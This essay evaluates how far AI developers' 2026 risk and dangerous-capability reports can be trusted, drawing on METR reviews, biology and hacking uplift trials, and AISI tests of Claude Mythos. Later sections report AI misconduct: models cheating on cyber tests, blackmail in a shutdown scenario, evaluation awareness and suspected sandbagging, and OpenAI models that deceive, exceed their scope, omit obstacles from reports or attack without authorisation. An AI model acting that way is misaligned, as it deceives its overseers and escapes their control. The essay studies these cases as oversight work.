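Evidence that a classifier works in a test doesn't show that it is running everywhere it should be. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Anthropic could therefore have given an incorrect description of its safeguards in good faith during those eleven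 months.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic still based its argument about automated research mainly on what its models could not do. The worry is that AI able to do AI research could speed up progress beyond what people can manage. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its tests of this ability were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

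METR reviewed this argument in the spring in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish that.

Their most serious objection to the survey was that the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen employees who each put the chance at 45 percent would all have answered "unlikely", as would 16 who put it at 1 percent. The sample was also small. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say no, as many as 18 percent of their colleagues could still say yes, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

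Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have corrected anyone who had misread the question in the other direction.

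One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. The accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50 percent, some of them after a follow-up, and one who gave no direct answer. METR called the inaccuracy a significant issue in its original review. It removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, and it recommends reading the original.

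METR also doubted that employees can judge how AI affects their work, citing its earlier trial in which programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. That trial might support Anthropic's conclusion, because the programmers overestimated the AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, Opus 4.6 was even further from replacing a researcher than they said. METR's stronger, related point is that people who have had a model for only a short time are poorly placed to judge the most anyone could do with it.

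A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic tried to rule out full automation, and progress could become much faster before that point. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose only the overall direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The public had also been using the model for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of science. Much of this evidence appeared only after the model's release, so it couldn't have justified the decision to release it. METR said that without this evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

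### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic was using a threshold that measured speed directly, a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI was contributing much. The public version of its new risk report said that progress was close to the threshold but had not reached it. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two.

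| Source | How much AI had sped up the work |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report | Slightly less than 2 as a central estimate, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from figures in the private report | 1.97, according to one of Anthropic's leading indicators |

The public wording, "less than two", is true of 1.97, but nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2 percent. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right. Readers of the public wording would naturally conclude that Anthropic was clearly below its threshold, when the company thought it might be above the threshold.

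In its favour, Anthropic also wrote in the private report that the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its best internal tests had become saturated. METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had shown it the private one.

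METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR doubted the company's conclusion about the early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence for it.

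Part of the difficulty is that "twice as fast" can refer to several things. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, the company's models need not have improved twice as fast, since progress also depends on computing power. If the pace of progress grew with the square root of researchers' output, for example, doubling that output would make progress only about 1.41 times as fast.

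### METR's own estimate

Alongside the review, METR published its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models for the project.

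The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. METR compared how fast the index rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it had risen since.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
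| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7 in an earlier system card. With only the public models, according to Mowshowitz, somebody could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and otherwise kept to its old pace.

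Press coverage tended to omit the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as those in benchmarks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on them reflects broader abilities.

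METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions and list the subjects of the missing evidence, which included algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that the redactions make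 the public rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR also says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

METR has less reason than Anthropic to want a particular answer, so its judgement is better evidence than another statement from the company. But METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with Anthropic's staff, and it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions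 could make it lose access to companies in future.

Other outside reviewers had less evidence to work with. METR (2026) based its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed both their review and METR's review in May, but it redacted neither.

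### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out Anthropic's definition of its threshold, which took effect in July. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

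METR's figures put the company very close to it. If AI supplied 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 2, then AI alone raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times the earlier rate. Anthropic would fall slightly short if AI had to account for the whole doubling, but not if it only had to be the main cause. METR also compared recent progress with one particular period, which may not have been the fastest before AI began to contribute.

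In early November, Anthropic told potential investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

This doesn't settle whether Anthropic was wrong in August, because its expectations may have changed since. The definition already included expected progress then, so if the company expected its next models to double the pace, it had met the threshold in August, whatever its existing models had done. Anthropic's internal forecasts from that summer could answer the question, but details of its forecasts are among the evidence it redacted.

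## Do the tests behind those reports measure real danger?

Developers' reports rely heavily on benchmarks, but a high score doesn't show how much more harm someone could do with the model. That depends on what people can already do without it, and on the parts of an attack that the benchmark leaves out. In biology, models that beat experts on written tests gave novices little measurable help in the largest laboratory trial so far, though the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. In hacking, at least one model has completed entire simulated attacks, but the networks had no active defenders.

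### Taking the model away

An uplift trial is an ablation in which the system under test is a person with some tools. Researchers randomly assign half of the participants to use the internet and an AI model, and the other half to use only the internet, then give everyone the same tasks. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift, or the model's marginal contribution.

In an uplift trial, the comparison group can use the internet because an attacker would have it too. A model that knows a lot about viruses may therefore give little uplift if people can find the same information with a search engine. The comparison group also has time to look for other ways of doing the task, so the trial is more like retraining a product without one of its parts than switching that part off.

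Uplift can be low even when danger is high. If any novice could already make a weapon with a search engine, the danger would be enormous, even though a model would add nothing.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report an eight-week trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone got safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques. Half could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The tasks stood in for stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model. One funder, an industry body called the Frontier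 Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The main measure, which the researchers fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

This is far from proof that the models don't help, because only nine people finished. If two more of the 77 people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group would finish. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the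 odds, which would have meant that about 12 percent of the model group finished.

More people completed the individual tasks, so those results are more informative. In one task, growing human cells, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Because so few people had finished the core tasks, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimate that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95 percent interval, 0.74 to 2.62), and that there is an 85.5 percent probability that the models help at all.

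The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks because anyone who gives up on a task early is missing from all its later steps, so a single early advantage can appear at each of them. Still, both the step results and the pooled estimate favor the model group, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably describes the results as a positive trend.

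### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much more uplift when novices answered questions and wrote code instead of working at a bench. The study used eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons, and people had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Accuracy more than tripled, from about 5 percent with only the internet to just over 17 percent with models, but people with models still got most answers wrong. The summary describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

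On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without. Experts without models scored 22.2 percent, though they had at most half an hour per question. Only ten novices took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models, so it is hard to know how well the result would hold for others.

The models didn't help on one long design task. Everyone working on it received the key scientific paper, and those with models scored 53 percent while those without scored 58. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper already supplied most of what the models could have added. If they are right, the models were redundant in the same way as HireVue's facial analysis, which added little to its language analysis. This result is less reliable than the others because some models refused to answer and the participants' instructions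 were accidentally missing a section.

### Why the advantage shrank in the laboratory

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The trial's results support this. If the whole advantage from the computer study had carried over, about 22 percent of Active Site's model group would have finished the core tasks, which is above the top of the trial's interval, about 17 percent.

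One explanation is time. Suppose that a project needs a workable plan and then some skilled work at the bench. After one afternoon, 5 percent of novices with the internet have a good plan, compared with 17 percent of those with a model. After eight weeks, the figures are 80 and 90 percent, because most people get there eventually. If 8 percent of people with a good plan then succeed at the bench, the shares who finish are

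0.80 × 8% = 6.4% without the model

0.90 × 8% = 7.2% with it

In groups the size of Active Site's, that is a difference of less than one person.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the model group's notebooks and chat records for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but many of them had ordered several sets and then used a wrong one. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, the original count had made clumsy bench work look like the main obstacle.

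| Stage of the task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Ordered any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56), though people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the bench anyway.

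This greatly affects how reassuring the trial is. Better models won't improve anyone's manual skills, but they will make fewer mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back in 2025. The newer models also handle badly written questions better.

Inexperience may be a weaker barrier than people assume. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it.

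### What benchmarks leave out

A benchmark usually gives the model a clear question written by an expert and marks the model's own answer. Novices using a model have to work out what to ask, notice wrong answers and act on the correct ones. In the computer study, the best models working alone often beat the novices using them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. Models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent.

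A trial can underestimate what a practised user could do with a model. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the group given access to models never uploaded a picture, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

Benchmarks are getting closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on multi-step biology tasks that use software tools, and the leading models match or beat experts. In one laboratory check, a robot successfully assembled DNA by following instructions an OpenAI model wrote. One success with a routine procedure doesn't show that robots can do the rest of a novice's bench work, but it does show why a trial of people doing lab work by hand won't settle the question permanently.

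### Trials take longer than releases

Active Site's trial tested models that are now well over a year old. In their November 2026 analysis, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as something for the future.

One of the trial's senior authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that setting up the trial took four people more than a year, while companies have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. Money was less of a problem than time, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one well-known biology benchmark. The author proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check what the faster benchmarks mean.

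Trials are needed more now that models beat experts on most of these benchmarks. Active Site's trial included only novices. Trained biologists may be better able to use a model's help, but a trial with teams of experts would be much harder to run, according to the post.

Even an accurate uplift figure doesn't translate directly into risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would put the chance of a human-caused outbreak twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found that models made people five times as successful. This is an opinion, and it warrants caution because, before the results came out, forecasters in the same exercise had expected 27 percent of the model group to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure.

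### Novice hackers

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a hacking trial of 157 people for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills, but the estimates for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. Novices got the most help with the first few questions.

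Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request. The trial therefore tested the models with their safeguards on, whereas Active Site's trial tested them with the classifiers off. It also used models from 2025.

A model can do all the work of hacking, which it can't do in a laboratory. A trial that measures how much a model helps a person therefore misses the possibility that the person only has to give it a target.

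### Checks on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it. According to Fort's summary in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws by itself, across every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic also said the model had built working attacks from some of the flaws. Most dangerous-capability reports play down what a model can do, but this one played it up and also served as an advertisement.

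AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, in AISI's own tests, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also had the model attack a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

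The three successes show that the model can take over this simulated network, but it is less clear whether it could take over a real one. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The test may also have understated the model's ability, since its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

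A month later, AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also took over a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. The rise from 3 to 6 on the first network could easily be luck, but the success on the second is new. Results like these go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then shortened that to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since beaten the faster trend. Scores can also mislead because models break the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026)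 reports AISI's July finding that all five models it checked had cheated on cyber tests, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs.

### Finding the flaw or recognising it

AISI's tests on simulated networks didn't cover Anthropic's most striking claim, that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in widely used software. Fort, who works at the security firm AISLE, examined part of that claim by giving eight small, cheap models the piece of code that contained one of the flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time. Another flaw, which was 27 years old, was harder, and only one of the eight gave a full analysis of it.

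The obvious objection is that Fort had already done the hard part by picking out the code for the models to examine. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares the two tasks to finding a needle in a haystack and telling a needle from a single straw. The test did not show that small models could find these flaws without help, and Fort says much the same about its limits.

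A follow-up test strengthens the reply. Fort ran six of the models again on the code with the first flaw and on a corrected version, three times each. They caught the flaw in all 18 runs, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them seriously flawed, a model with that rate of false alarms would flag the flawed function and more than 6,600 sound ones. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than code that closely resembles a known flaw, but even a rate of 1 percent would produce about 100 false alarms alongside the one real flaw. One model made no mistakes on either version, but with only three runs on the corrected code, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as 63 percent.

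Fort answers that a good system around the model can narrow the search and filter out false alarms. AISLE, which runs such a system, has a commercial interest in this argument, but it has also found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. That is good evidence that finding unknown flaws doesn't require Mythos Preview, but it isn't evidence that the small models would be enough, because AISLE used a range of models for this work, including some of Anthropic's.

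An ablation could separate the model's contribution from the system's. Testers would run the same system on whole programs, first with Mythos Preview and then with a small model, and count the confirmed flaws and false alarms. They would also need to have both models build working attacks in a safe test environment. Fort only asked the small models to describe how an attack might work, and thinks Mythos Preview may have a real lead in devising one under tight technical constraints.

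## Does the record of product claims tell us how far to trust dangerous-capability reports?

The record gives some reason to doubt these reports, but it doesn't show how much, or whether a particular report is more likely to overstate a danger or understate it. Someone who wanted to draw more from it could argue like this:

1. Sellers' claims about AI often fail when outsiders test them.
2. Dangerous-capability reports come from companies with similar incentives.
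3. The reports face no stronger checks.
4. Readers should therefore discount them about as much as they discount advertisements.

### Are AI developers like other sellers?

The first premise is true only in a weak sense, because nobody knows how often such claims fail and many of the failures were only partial. Even if we knew the failure rate for one kind of company, it would be hard to apply to another. Employers couldn't easily tell whether HireVue's facial analysis worked, whereas programmers would notice within days if a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't write code.

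The developers' own advertising is a closer comparison. The leading models kept nearly all of their scores on fresh arithmetic problems, and the best entries on SWE-bench Verified kept most of theirs on a cleaner subset. That is a fairly good record, but companies wanted high scores in these cases, so it is weak evidence of how hard they look for an ability when a low score would be more convenient.

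### Do developers gain from a low score or a high one?

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can let a developer release a model sooner and with fewer safeguards. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that companies have clear financial reasons to have the best model on the market. When OpenAI withheld a model in September, some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

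Other writers think companies profit from seeming dangerous. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), when people in the industry give such warnings, "they mean that their own work is maximally important" and needs unprecedented investment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that within a single fortnight in June, both companies called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to sell shares.

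Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent outcome. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the risk in 2013, before the company existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

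This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry to raise their share price, but much weaker evidence that any particular report is accurate. The survey had no question about whether an existing model was above a threshold, and people who are sincerely afraid of AI may be quick to see danger in an ambiguous result.

A warning can also be both sincere and good for business. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese account of a discussion among editors at the news site TechCrunch, reports that one editor thought investors might value a company more highly because its models seemed dangerous. Another answered that recent incidents looked less like planned publicity than like signs that companies didn't fully control their software. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk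 less about doom, while another considered the company's warnings credible.

The incentive to exaggerate probably depends on the ability. Security companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in software, and investors may welcome one that speeds up AI research. Buyers seem unlikely to pay more for a model because it could help with a biological weapon or because it deceives its users. Exaggeration is therefore a bigger worry in reports about hacking and automated research than in reports about biological weapons or deception.

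### The case that companies exaggerate

The fiercest argument has been about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, concluded that people should "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until someone independently verifies them. Newport noted that Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 unknown flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on a well-known security benchmark, up from 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6, a gain Newport called solid incremental progress. A security researcher had pointed out that Mythos Preview's attack on Firefox worked only with some common protections switched off.

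That benchmark result is more impressive than it sounds, since the model's failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent. Newport also cited two reports that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. A commenter replied that both reports came from the same experiment, the one in which Fort gave the models the relevant code.

The best outside evidence for Newport's view came a month later from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Zaruko (2026) reports that a Mythos scan of curl's code produced one confirmed low-severity vulnerability, three false positives and one ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing".

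There may have been little left to find in curl. Stenberg himself writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Mozilla's scan of Firefox, by contrast, led to 271 patched vulnerabilities, according to a SecurityWeek report cited by Machine Herald (2026). AISI's tests on simulated networks, which didn't depend on Anthropic's word, also showed a clear advance over Opus 4.6.

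Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions another objection, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's model was unique, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous, since both models may have been dangerous.

Tests of how a model tends to behave are easier to exaggerate than tests of what it can do. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers got models to blackmail a fictional person who planned to shut them down. The researchers kept closing off the harmless options. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, said the aim was a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". In a report that July, AISI complained that researchers often interpret such tests in "exaggerated or unwarranted ways", and David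 Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the researchers' method was "effectively designed to grab headlines". The experiment shows that the models could resort to blackmail, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use, and many of the headlines left that unclear.

### The case that companies understate the danger

People who find the reports too reassuring can point to the weak elicitation in Meta's hacking tests and to METR's doubts about Anthropic's August risk report. They also worry about models that can tell when they are being tested.

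OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, showed more signs of this "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects evaluations "to be more misleading over time", so that similar scores from one model to the next mean "we are losing ground". The new model did slightly worse on some of OpenAI's biological tests. Mowshowitz wondered whether it was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, but said this was more a general worry than a conclusion from the scores.

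SecureBio, an outside group that evaluates AI models for biological risks, also found mixed changes in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model scored about 3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on two virology tests but lower on two other biology tests. This makes it unlikely that the small drop came from a lack of effort by OpenAI's testers. But SecureBio's results can't rule out sandbagging, because a model that did badly on purpose for OpenAI could have done the same for SecureBio.

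### Do the reports face stronger checks?

The third premise is false for at least some recent models. SecureBio chose its own methods and received access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release, including a version without biological safeguards. With OpenAI's separate filters off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of the requests in one biosecurity test. Comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, a British nonprofit. HireVue's published audits, by contrast, never tested whether its scores predicted job performance.

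These checks exist largely because developers agree to them. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said "the referee is absent", since the US government was still working out its rules for reviewing models before release. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly hold companies to safety frameworks the companies wrote themselves.

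Customers also provide a weaker check on safety reports than on advertisements. A gardener whose plants keep dying will eventually stop trusting the tomato app. If a report wrongly clears a model, people may learn of the mistake only when somebody misuses the model.

### How much credit did OpenAI earn for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in October (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that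 the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions.

These alignment tests looked at how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do. They still bear on trust because OpenAI published a result that hurt it. The announcement came the day before its developer conference, and Jackson saw signs that investors were already reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Jackson expected some people to call the decision a publicity stunt. A stunt seems unlikely, since few customers want an agent that misleads them about its work. The bad test results were almost certainly real.

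The decision is less informative about how bad a result has to be before OpenAI withholds a model. The company said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds close to one of the two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI withheld, although GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than that model. GPT-6 Astra meanwhile stayed on sale, although AISI reported on the day of the announcement that it had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

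We also can't tell from one admission how many bad results a company keeps to itself. Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves "a fair bit of credit", but notes that the company seems to have waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

How much credit a company gets for admitting that a model is dangerous should depend on what it gives up, and it gives up less if it sells the model anyway. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and released it with additional safeguards. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting the self-improvement finding "rather than dodging", which is fair, but the company gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

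It can be hard to tell what a company has given up by holding back a model. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who called Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview "quite a costly one for them". The essay suggests instead that the model may not have been ready and that Anthropic was building excitement before its share sale. AISI's tests show that the hacking ability was real, but they can't show why Anthropic restricted the model.

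### Which way do the errors point?

The usual errors in advertised scores, such as contamination, make a product look better than it is. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, contamination could cause a false alarm, but weak elicitation can hide a real danger.

A reader who discounts every score as if it were an advertising claim could therefore make an error worse. Suppose a developer says that its model solves 40 percent of a set of hacking challenges and that 50 percent would be worrying. A reader who remembers that coding scores often fall by a tenth on cleaner tests might lower the 40 percent to 36. But if the testers gave the model too few attempts, a better estimate might be 60 percent.

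The effect of such errors on what readers should believe is easier to see with 1,000 imaginary models, of which 200 (20 percent) are above a capability threshold. A test wrongly flags 5 percent of the 800 safe models, so it flags 40 and clears 760. If weak elicitation makes the test miss half of the dangerous models, it clears 100 of those too. The chance that a model is dangerous despite a "below threshold" report is then

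100 / (100 + 760) = 11.6%

With better elicitation, the test might miss only a tenth of the dangerous models, or 20 of them, and the chance would be

20 / (20 + 760) = 2.6%

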